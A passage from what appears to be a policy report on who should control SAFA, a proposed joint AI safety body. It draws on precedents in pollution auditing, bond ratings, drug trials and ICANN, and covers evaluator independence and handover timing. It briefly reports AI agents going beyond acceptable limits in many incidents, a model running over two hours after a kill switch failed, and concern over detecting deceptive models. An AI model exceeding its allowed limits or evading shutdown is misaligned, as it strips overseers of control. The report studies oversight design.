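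The dirtiest plants did most of the cleaning up, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent when a plant was only slightly over. Accurate audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. SAFA could copy the auditors' terms, but no agency is due to act on its findings.

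### Payment without selection

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, and they had too few plants to test each one separately. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Paying auditors from a central pool does little good if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to cover the sampling. Without repeat readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the numbers, or accept a bribe from the plant.

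There is weaker evidence about two of the parts. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, with no similar jump elsewhere. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system soon after a college checked one of their clients. Both results, like the studies of American audit inspections, suggest that checking the examiners has an effect of its own.

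The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so their experiment did not test whether auditors would stay honest if factories funded the pool. Gujarat's later reform came closer to that arrangement. Since 2015, plants have paid a fixed amount for their audits. According to J-PAL, software assigns the auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence who audits whom.

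Factory money should do little harm on these terms, because a plant that cannot choose its auditor, dismiss one or change the fee has no legitimate way to reward a favourable report. It could still offer a bribe, so the repeat readings matter. The same reasoning supports letting AI developers pay for a joint body once they have given up the power to choose and reward its testers. But neither J-PAL nor 3ie, which helped pay for the experiment, reports how accurate the statewide audits have been.

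The state also omitted an important part of the package, outside rechecking. The regulator's leaders approved it in 2012, along with random assignment and fixed fees, but had to wait three years for the court's permission. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that the regulator had introduced the other two measures but was still reviewing the reports itself instead of paying academic experts to repeat readings on site. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that money, staffing or the influence of existing auditors may have been the obstacle.

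Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar reforms but continued to let plants certify their own compliance. India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. Its August 2025 rules assign projects to auditors at random and bar auditors with financial or professional ties to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

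AI developers might also accept the easier parts of such a package and postpone the rechecks. A central fund with fixed fees would look like a serious reform, and outsiders would have trouble noticing that nobody was rechecking the evaluators' work.

### Too few developers and no true reading

Random assignment works best with many examiners. If only two teams were qualified to test frontier models, a developer would have an even chance of getting the friendlier one, and it would know both teams well after a few launches.

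Random rechecks also deter less when each examiner does only a few jobs. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants a year. With a 20 per cent chance of a recheck at each plant, a team with 15 plants had about a 96 per cent chance of at least one recheck (1 − 0.8¹⁵). At the same rate, a team that tested three AI models a year would have a 49 per cent chance. The joint body could solve this by repeating every test, but that would take about twice the computing power and staff time.

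It is harder to find an AI equivalent of the engineering colleges' readings, which covered the same pollutants at the same places and used the same methods. If two teams disagreed about whether an AI model would help someone build a weapon, neither result would obviously be the standard for judging the other. They might disagree only because one team asked better questions. Paying the teams for agreement could make them less honest, since each would have a reason to report what it expected the other to find.

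The body could instead reward teams for finding planted flaws, as in a trial of Hassabis's protocol, but these rewards would cover only dangers that somebody had thought to plant.

Frequent reassignment would also give examiners less time to learn a client's affairs. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may suit examiners who need that time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar point about AI evaluators, who have to learn each developer's systems again when they rotate. A body could assign a team to a developer for two or three years and still give the developer no say in the choice.

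### Who pays for bond ratings

Companies borrow money by selling bonds, and rating agencies grade how likely the companies are to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and S&P did the same in 1974 (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*).

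For four years, investors paid S&P while issuers paid Moody's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. In the published version of their study, they report that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's during this period. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's.

S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, meaning those likely to bring in higher fees or of lower credit quality. A general change in S&P's standards in 1974 would probably have affected other bonds too. Strobl and Xia, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, later found similarly that an issuer-paid agency's ratings differed more from those of an investor-paid rival when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

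Higher ratings could still have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after agencies began charging issuers, they became better and quicker at predicting defaults than investor-paid agencies. One possible reason is that companies share information more willingly when they are paying for the rating. An agency could also have learned more about companies in general while giving overly high ratings to the ones that paid the most.

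Researchers can bring evidence to this debate because some bonds eventually default, and they can compare those defaults with the ratings. A joint AI body would rarely have such an outcome to compare with its evaluations, and it should not want to wait for one.

Charging the users of ratings doesn't remove the conflict either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which the paying investor's position biased participants' ratings. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who might scrutinise the rating. Businesses that buy access to frontier models could have a similar interest in lenient tests, especially if a delay would hold up their own products. A levy on those businesses would therefore need the same protections as a levy on developers.

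In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to take payment upfront. This protects the fee for the current rating, but an unhappy issuer can still take its next bond to another agency. The auditors AI companies hire under the White House Accord will be in much the same position as the rating agencies, because each company chooses its own. A joint body with no competitors would make it harder for developers to shop around, provided they could not leave it.

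### Industry money in drug trials

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled 75 studies of whether a trial's funding was associated with its results. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these studies covered more than 8,000 trials, and the review reached much the same conclusions as earlier reviews.

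*How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes an earlier Cochrane review of 48 papers. The review found that industry-sponsored studies were more likely to report that a drug or device worked and to conclude that it was beneficial, and less likely to find harms.

The same association appears in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. Among trials funded only by industry, 279 of 303 (92 per cent) favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 85 of 106 (80 per cent) of those funded jointly by industry and others. Trials with an industry employee among the authors also favoured the sponsor more often than those without one. Results were slightly more favourable when only industry analysts handled the data, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

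These figures do not prove that money biased the results. A company has good reason to pay for a large trial mainly when it already expects the drug to work, and other doctors may be more likely to cite a success. Sponsors can also choose the question, the comparison treatment and which results to publish. Comparing trials by their funding therefore can't separate the effect of payment from the effect of control.

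These studies are most relevant to AI developers' tests of their own models and the outside research they commission. They are less informative about a joint body whose funders cannot choose the tests. Still, they suggest that the source of funding can matter even when researchers share scientific methods. AI evaluators have less settled methods than drug trials, which usually follow written protocols and measure what happens to patients, so a sponsor's preferences would have more room to affect the evaluators' conclusions.

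### An institute that carmakers and government fund together

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston is a closer precedent for a joint AI body, because competing companies pay it to study harm from their own products. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor vehicle industry chartered it in 1980. Each side provides half of HEI's core funds, according to Heierbacher's *Health Effects Institute (United States)* (2010). For 2015 to 2020, the government contributed a $25 million grant, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019).

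HEI's funding is spread among many companies. GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review, reported that 24 car and engine manufacturers helped fund HEI. If they split the industry's half of the core budget equally, each supplied about 2 per cent of the total, compared with a third for each of SAFA's founders if they also split their funding equally.

HEI has a governing board of directors and separate expert committees for research and review. It aims to inform controversial decisions but takes no policy positions based on its science. Its board worries that people would otherwise read each new result as support for a position HEI had already taken. SAFA could not avoid policy positions in this way, since its main job would be to write standards.

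HEI's best-known test began with the Harvard Six Cities study. Harvard researchers had followed more than 8,000 people for 14 to 16 years and found that mortality was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. An American Cancer Society study covered more than 552,000 people. In 1997 the EPA relied on both studies when it tightened its air quality standards and extended them to fine particles, according to Down To Earth's *Drive against diesel*.

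The EPA, industry and Congress all called for a reanalysis of the two studies. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) organised an independent one with access to all the data, according to its slides. The reanalysis, which HEI published in 2000, upheld the studies' main findings. The result was awkward for the industry, which paid half of HEI's core costs and whose engines emit fine particles.

This result shows that an industry-backed body can confirm findings that are costly to its funders, though one such result cannot show that HEI is always impartial. Confirming them was easier because the government matched the industry's money and the carmakers did not own the data, so they could not withhold it. It also helped that the findings concerned air pollution in general, so no carmaker had to delay a particular new car. A joint AI body, by contrast, might delay one company's launch while its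 rivals went ahead.

HEI's design would therefore suit the AI Safety Fund better than a body that tests individual models. Companies and a government could jointly pay for research on, say, whether current tests can detect a deceptive model, and independent experts could choose the projects and review the results. HEI's procedures would be too slow for deciding whether to release a model. The reanalysis came out three years after the EPA issued its new standards. In the 1986 review, GAO found that six years after its founding, HEI had completed only four projects and had 49 under way.

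### What researchers know about AI evaluators

Nobody appears to have run an experiment like Gujarat's on AI evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) calls for research on when and why evaluators give biased results. It suggests managing financial conflicts through disclosure and recusal, but says political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain.

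Disclosure is a popular proposal. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of private companies that rank AI models, suggests that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement". Brundage and colleagues say that publishing the terms of an audit may improve its quality when the client pays. But in Gujarat the regulator already knew that plants chose and paid their auditors, and the auditors still filed false reports. Disclosure probably works only if someone who reads it can reject the audit.

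*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* goes further and proposes that evaluators have full editorial control, with no significant commercial ties to the developers they assess and no payments that depend on the outcome. A joint body could still pay a bonus for accuracy, as the researchers in Gujarat did, because an evaluator would earn the same bonus for a correct pass as for a correct failure.

Developers control access to their models, which gives them leverage over examiners no matter who pays. As *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out, researchers who probe a model risk losing access to it or facing legal threats. A firm can refuse an examiner even when the law requires one. In Gujarat, plants that failed to submit an audit risked being closed and losing their water and electricity, yet about 30 per cent of plants in the experiment submitted none in a given year. Some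 of these had closed or claimed to be exempt.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a developer could not pass by withholding information. Such a finding would put some pressure on a developer that wanted to reassure its customers, even if no law required it to cooperate.

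Computer simulations cannot yet fill the gap in the evidence. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market with six developers and one evaluator, in which language models can play organisations such as a developer's strategy team. The simulation has an optional setting for a captured evaluator, but it leaves out competing evaluators, conflict-of-interest disclosure and the effect of an evaluator's reputation. Dave and colleagues present it as a way to generate hypotheses, which others would have to test on real institutions.

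A joint body could run some of those tests cheaply. It could give qualified evaluators the same model outputs and randomly vary what it told them about who was paying and who would decide on their next contract. If those told that the developer would decide reported fewer dangers than the others, the body would have direct evidence that control over contracts affects findings. It would not need to know how dangerous the model really was, because all the evaluators would have judged the same outputs.

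## Should developers cede control, and to whom?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will probably decide who controls SAFA before anyone runs such an experiment. Supporters of ceding control argue that outsiders distrust findings a developer could have changed, that companies won't keep a safety promise once it becomes too expensive, and that established companies can use safety rules to shut out competitors. Opponents fear that an independent body would learn less, answer to nobody or lose its funding.

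### Findings a developer could have changed

A clean test result is less reassuring if the developer could have altered it. This argument assumes that outsiders know the developer had both the power and a reason to change the result, and that they cannot check it themselves.

Suppose people believe that 30 per cent of new models have a serious flaw. A body's tests catch 80 per cent of the flawed models and never fail a sound one. Out of 100 models, 70 sound ones and six flawed ones will pass, so a model that passes has about an 8 per cent chance of being flawed. If the developers on the board turn half the failures into passes, another 12 flawed models pass, and the chance rises to about 20 per cent.

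When a developer controls the body that evaluates its model, nobody can tell an honest pass from an arranged one. This hurts developers with sound models too, so they could gain by giving up a power they never intended to use. But people have more reason to believe a failing result if the developer could have blocked it.

In Gujarat, factories chose and paid their auditors, who underreported pollution. Nuclear operators control INPO, which grades their plants, but they have a reason to want strict grades. They also own the insurer that relies on those grades, so a generous grade could cost them money. AI developers have no similar reason to be strict with one another.

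Customers may not notice who controls SAFA. If they trust a pass simply because three famous companies back it, the founders have less to gain from ceding control, even though that trust would make a lenient test more harmful to the public.

### Promises that become expensive

A company may sincerely promise to delay a dangerous model. Supporters of ceding control expect the company to lose more from the delay than it planned for. They also expect that the members of a joint body will then overrule the body if keeping the promise would hurt them more than breaking it.

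One member cannot overrule the body alone, because its two rivals can outvote it and might be glad to hold it to its word. But members of joint bodies have often protected one another. The NASD's dealers did not act against their own pricing custom for years, and the chemical industry's association never expelled a member for breaking its codes. With only three founders, each would know that it might need the same protection after its next test.

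Developers sometimes make large sacrifices voluntarily. An OpenAI spokesperson said in the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. But OpenAI decides when to resume, and its pause would reassure people more if someone else had to agree that the danger had passed.

### Rules that shut out competitors

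On 13 September, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, explained the charge that the leading American labs were forming a cartel. He accepts that AI needs guardrails. According to The Straits Times, he disputes who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests they protect.

His argument works only if safety rules cost small companies more than large ones, if large companies benefit from that difference, and if controlling the rules lets large companies set those costs. The first assumption is easy to accept. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

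The leading labs also have a lead to protect. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says these labs are vulnerable to cheaper competitors. The article cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed American models by just over four months. If SAFA's reviews delayed open-weight models two months longer than closed ones, that gap would grow by about half.

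Von Thun also thinks that many of the labs' views on safety are genuine, and Gomez runs a competitor that would benefit from lighter rules. But we can see the problem without settling anyone's motives, because market makers at the NASD obstructed newcomers when they had the chance.

Independent directors might still adopt an expensive test because they thought it necessary. Cohere would have to pay for it, but Gomez would have less reason to call the arrangement a cartel. Giving smaller developers some board seats would help too, since independent experts may not know what a test costs a company with 50 employees.

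The founders also have a legal reason to cede control. US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay products could qualify. According to Mackenzie Austin's *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026), developers have called this the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety. The White House Accord approved regular meetings to set safety standards, which Austin thinks looks like a soft antitrust waiver.

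Austin adds that the administration could also use antitrust law as a threat. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law, had opened an investigation of several signatories weeks before the signing, though it concerned harm to consumers. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, announced the investigation the morning after the signing. The administration could therefore allow coordination it liked but prosecute companies for a slowdown it opposed.

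Ceding control would reduce this risk without removing it. A court would more readily believe that a delay served safety if the people who ordered it had no stake in it. But the developers would still have agreed with one another to obey such orders, and the Accord probably wouldn't stop a competitor from suing them.

### What could go wrong after a transfer

Developers might tell an independent body less than they would tell one they controlled. Nuclear operators are candid with INPO partly because it keeps its grades secret. However, an independent body can keep secrets too. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits it did not run, examine internal records, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Their report revealed how large the attack had been. But OpenAI was under intense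 public pressure at the time, and it might be less open about an incident the public had not heard of.

The law could make it safer for AI companies to disclose incidents. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an Australian parliamentary committee wants to limit when the authorities can use information about an incident against the AI company that volunteered it. A joint body could adopt a similar rule for its own penalties, though it could not protect a company from prosecutors.

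Another fear is that independent directors would answer to nobody, even if they wasted money or kept using a bad test. Public authorities could approve the appointments without having a say in individual findings, as they do for international accounting standards. Fixed terms and published methods would also help hold directors accountable.

OpenAI's history suggests that a board is at least as likely to be too weak as too strong. Gadinis writes that the company's nonprofit board was supposed to check its chief executive but collapsed when it confronted him. He concludes that a charter alone does not ensure compliance, and that an outsider has to inspect whether people follow the procedures. A joint body's trustees would need the same outside inspection.

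The state of evaluation science is a more serious objection to ceding control. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Redwood's Alex Mallen said it was very hard to know whether a result meant much outside the test setting. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel said evaluations were becoming less accurate as AI systems became more complex. Independent directors could therefore stop a safe model or pass a dangerous one, and they would usually know less about the model than its developer.

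But uncertain methods make it easier for a developer in control of a body to choose a test that its model would pass. The uncertainty is a better argument for limiting what the body can order than for leaving it under the companies' control. Its directors could publish results, explain their doubts and ask for more tests, but not stop a launch because of one score.

Funders may also leave, and long financial commitments only postpone that choice. But if a company has to leave because it can't overrule a finding, its departure is public, and customers and investors can ask why. If it could overrule the finding in a private board meeting, outsiders would never learn of the dispute.

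Finally, whoever takes over might be worse than the developers. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) describes two occasions this year when federal officials acted against Anthropic. In February, after the company refused some contract terms, the defence secretary designated it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign entities. A federal court blocked the move. In June, officials imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after the models launched, and Anthropic said the order did not detail the security concern.

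Officials may also prefer secrecy. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* cites news that the administration had asked CAISI, the government's testing centre, to stop publishing its model assessments. If officials asked the same of SAFA, the public might learn less than it would from a body run by developers.

These episodes are good reasons not to give one administration all eight powers. They are much weaker reasons for developers to keep those powers, since developers could cede them to others, such as trustees. Trustees would also face political pressure, as the accounting board did in 2008, but a president could not simply dismiss them.

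### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

Until this year, Congress could try to protect a federal regulator from the president by limiting his power to dismiss its leaders. From the FTC's creation in 1914, its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners without citing any of these grounds, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

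On 29 June 2026, Slaughter lost in the Supreme Court by six votes to three. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone. Officials who use that power act for him, so he must be able to dismiss them at will. The Court found that the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, investigates companies and decides cases against them, and sues in federal court. It overruled whatever remained of a 1935 precedent that had allowed protection from at-will dismissal.

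Gadinis uses the ruling to argue against every plan for a federal AI regulator. He writes that all federal agencies except the Federal Reserve now answer to the White House, so the president could dismiss the head of an AI regulator too. He raises the same objection to the Treasury's idea of a FINRA for AI, because it would report to an official the president can fire.

The Court decided only the FTC's case and declined to define the limits of executive power. It noted that some offices created by Congress have no executive power, and contrasted the power to sue with powers of "an investigative and informative nature". On the same day, it upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors in a separate case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

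Gadinis is still right about the kind of agency he most wants to avoid, a regulator that could block a model's release, because it would almost certainly use executive power. Congress might have more freedom to protect the leaders of an institute from removal if it only tested models and published the results, but the courts have not settled that.

Congress could also make an agency harder to steer by requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority vote, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. On a five-member commission with three members from the president's party, a four-vote rule would require at least one vote from the other party. The president could respond by dismissing the other two, leaving a commission unable to pass anything. Developers would then be unable to release any model if they needed the commission's approval, but free to release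 every model if the commission had to vote to block one.

### Choosing a recipient

Gadinis favours independent standard-setters like those in accounting. They would set rules for frontier labs, and auditors would check that each lab had followed them. He argues that the labs already have much of the material, since they publish safety frameworks and descriptions of each model's limits. But he says nobody independent checks whether they followed their own procedures.

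This arrangement would protect the people writing the standards from both the companies and the president. It would protect the auditors less. If each lab chose and paid its own auditors, they would have the same conflict of interest as the ones in Gujarat. Trustees also could not enforce a standard without a government's backing.

Amodei wants a federal agency that, from its first day, could block a release. It would have authority over companies that never joined SAFA, and voters could hold the president responsible for its decisions. The Supreme Court's majority thought that this accountability came from the president's power to dismiss officials. But a president who disliked one developer could use the agency against it. Under Trump, who has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "hoax", the agency might instead do very little. Wilf-Townsend adds that agencies have struggled to hire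 expensive specialists and often take years to write rules.

Altman has suggested a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries. Unlike a purely American agency, it could reach foreign developers outside the US market, but governments would first have to agree on it.

A mixed board would divide the power. Austin argues that AI governance should be representative, transparent and accountable, and cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. A nine-seat board could consist of three independent experts, two public representatives, two smaller developers and two founding companies. Under a simple majority, no group could pass a motion alone, and the founders would need three allies to block one.

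A board with public representatives could still end up close to the industry. Many of FINRA's public governors had spent long careers in finance, so who chooses the public representatives matters as much as how many seats they hold. Consumer groups or legislators could nominate the representatives, who would need their own technical staff to avoid relying on the developers' explanations.

Australia plans to create a regulator by law. On 10 November its government announced mandatory rules for all frontier AI companies that operate there, with "significant penalties" for breaking them. The same day, it released recommendations from a review of how OpenAI's agents had got into a government health website. Companies would have to:

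- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- report incidents to the government rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes

The new regulator would enforce these duties with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. A company could not escape the duties by leaving a joint body. It could leave Australia, though, which would cost it far less than leaving the US market. Piper Alderman notes that the government has not published draft legislation, set a start date or defined a frontier company. It is also not yet clear how independent the regulator would be from ministers, or who would carry out the evaluations.

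An independently controlled SAFA could provide some of those evaluations. In the United States, the best arrangement would probably combine independent trustees with a law that compels developers to cooperate. Several public authorities could share the power to approve the trustees, so that no single president could replace them. State agencies could also provide a check, because the president cannot dismiss state officials. Illinois already requires annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Wilf-Townsend, though Congress could override state laws.

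### Paying evaluators that developers never ran

Developers could avoid a difficult handover by paying organisations they have never controlled. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce among the small groups that developers are now asking for help. These groups already have staff and methods. If one did poor work, a developer's critics could point to another's results.

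A developer can influence an evaluator without a seat on its board, as METR's case shows. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic give METR access to models before release, and that the labs it works with provide computing credits. Large tests use a lot of computing power, so a lab could delay METR's work by withholding the credits, and could stop it by withholding the model. OpenAI also had a right to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusing cash fees would therefore not make an evaluator fully independent.

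An evaluation body's staff can also have conflicts of interest. Tech Policy Press warns that they may own shares in an AI company or later take a job at one they examined. People who come from the labs often cannot sell their shares straight away, so a body that hires only people without shares will miss some of the best candidates.

In September Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman quickly made the same promise for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could see models that a company uses only internally and watch how it makes decisions, which would fill a large gap left by tests of finished products. But an evaluator who reports only to the chief executive is closer to an internal adviser than an outside examiner, and CNBC reports that the companies have not settled whom the evaluators would report to, who would pay them or how much they would see.

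Laws could take some of these choices away from developers. In September, California's governor signed one law setting standards for evaluators' organisations and another creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether to make embedding compulsory for the most powerful systems. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator behind both laws, warned in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators still sign contracts with the companies they examine.

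Separate contracts also make developers hard to compare, since each may choose a different evaluator and test. SAFA could help by collecting the money and assigning outside evaluators without testing anything itself, provided the developers ceded control of the assignments.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and another of the three had worked on it.

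Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had been given access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

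OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers violated its policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The company also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, including continued work with outside researchers, and was completing contracts with outside assessors.

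The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that OpenAI had accused the researchers of giving confidential information to a safety organisation. METR declined to comment to NPR. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and companies often keep such matters private, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The researchers could also have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly because it disliked their criticism.

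Even if OpenAI was justified, the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder. Evaluators need employees who will explain a confusing log or tell them which system to examine. Korbak said talking to METR was part of his job. If employees do not know which conversations could get them fired, they will say as little as possible, and evaluators will learn little from them, however good their contract is.

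Developers and evaluators should therefore agree in writing on what employees may share, and let someone outside the company settle disputes. A joint body could also require every member to explain, in confidence, why it had dismissed any employee who worked with the body's evaluators. A small nonprofit that needed continued access would find it hard to ask for this.

### The case for each function

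Developers can cede control of some of a joint body's functions and keep others.

| Function | Case for ceding control | Why | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Weak | Members can check a jailbreak themselves, and they need to trust one another. Serious incidents are different because they may endanger the public. | Companies can run routine sharing but should report serious incidents to a public authority |
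| Research grants | Strong | People distrust research that a developer may have steered, and choosing projects requires few company secrets. | Independent trustees |
| Standards | Strong | Founders could write rules that hurt competitors, and the work could survive the loss of one funder. | Independent trustees, with public representatives and smaller developers on the board |
| Testing | Strong, but a transfer alone is not enough | Developers could suppress bad results. After a transfer, they could still withhold models. | Independent trustees, with a law that guarantees access |
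| Certifying auditors | Very strong | Companies should not decide who is fit to examine them, and certification does not require access to their models. | Independent trustees, with government approval of the criteria |
| Ordering a slowdown | Strong, but not to a private board | Funders would have the most to lose, so they should not decide. A private board would face antitrust problems and would have to rely on unsettled tests. | A public authority acting under a law, with advice from the joint body |

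## When and in what order to transfer control

SAFA's founders could agree to every transfer in that table and still keep control for years by promising to hand it over later. They could tie the handover to a date, a condition the body has to meet, or an event such as a serious accident. Companies can delay some of these triggers much more easily than others.

### Four ways to time a handover

If the founders give up control on the body's first day, they can delay the transfer only by delaying the launch. They would still decide when to launch, because they sign the charter, and they could still pick friendly directors at the outset. The main drawback is that the new directors would take over an organisation with no staff, no tests and no agreed access to models, and would need the founders' help with all three.

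A fixed date gives the founders time to build the organisation first, and nobody has to judge whether the date has arrived. But funders could still amend the charter to move it, or leave the body so unprepared that a transfer on time looked reckless. A charter would also not really set a date if it said only that the founders would "aim" to leave by 2029. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies in the White House Accord promised only to "aim" for one of their January deadlines.

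A condition ties the transfer to the body's readiness, but someone has to judge when that condition is met. Hassabis did not say who would judge this for his own trigger for compulsory testing. If the founders were the judges, they could delay the transfer by repeatedly asking for more evidence. Even with an outside judge, they could underfund the validation study or withhold the models it needed.

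Founders who wait for validated tests before transferring control could wait a very long time, because the science of testing AI models is unsettled. Keeping control in the meantime would not make an unproven test more accurate, even though insisting on proof first would sound responsible.

The trigger could also be an event, such as a new law or a serious incident. Everyone can see when a law takes effect, although companies can lobby to block or delay it. Incidents are harder to classify. Fladgate relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. In another case, on 20 September, an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it. A low threshold for what counts as serious would start the handover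 at once, while a high one might not start it until after a catastrophe.

The developer involved in an incident usually learns of it first, so it could delay the transfer by calling the incident minor or not disclosing it. An outside panel with access to the companies' incident logs would have to decide which incidents trigger the transfer. Even then, the transfer would begin in the middle of a crisis. A similar problem left a gap of almost six months in American audit oversight after Enron.

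Founders can combine these triggers in the charter with "and" or "or". If they use "and", control passes only when the set date has arrived and the tests have been validated, so anyone who can delay the validation can delay the transfer. If they use "or", control passes as soon as either condition is met. The US government attached a condition to its date for giving up control of the internet's address system, and it gave up control 16 years late.

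### How the US government let go of ICANN

The domain name system translates internet names into the numbers computers use to find one another. It starts from a master list of endings such as .com and .org, called the root zone file. For practical purposes, an ending that is not on the list does not exist. The US government originally paid for much of this system. In 1998 it transferred management to a new nonprofit in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), but kept supervising it.

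In its draft policy of January 1998, the government promised to phase out its oversight by 30 September 2000 at the latest. Many people who commented on the draft asked for a faster timetable. The final version, published in the Federal Register (1998), kept the same "outside" date, but only to the extent that the new corporation was "established and operationally stable". This left the government to judge whether ICANN had met that condition.

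The date passed, and the Commerce Department kept supervising ICANN under a series of agreements. It also had a contract that let it approve changes to the root zone file. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* (2016), the department never refused a change that ICANN wanted. Internet users still saw the contract as a backstop, because it would let the United States act if ICANN went bankrupt or a single interest captured it.

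On 14 March 2014 the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, announced that it would give up this role if ICANN's community could agree on an acceptable plan. The plan needed broad support, and it had to:

- support the "multistakeholder" model, in which businesses, engineers, civil society and governments all take part in decisions
- keep the domain name system secure and stable
- meet the needs of its customers around the world
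- keep the internet open

NTIA also ruled out any plan that would replace it with a government or an intergovernmental organisation. Anyone could check whether a plan met that requirement. The requirement to keep the internet open was much vaguer, and NTIA decided whether a plan met it. In August 2015 the GAO found that NTIA still had no formal framework for evaluating a plan.

Writing the plan took two years. The groups responsible for internet numbers and technical protocols met the January 2015 deadline for their parts, but the group working on domain names missed it. Its task was harder because ICANN did the domain name work itself, and the group had to decide who would supervise ICANN after the government withdrew. It proposed that a new subsidiary do the work while ICANN took over NTIA's supervisory role.

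Congress also caused delays. Some members feared that hostile governments would gain influence over the internet, and in fiscal years 2015 and 2016 Congress barred NTIA from spending money to give up its role. NTIA extended the contract by a year.

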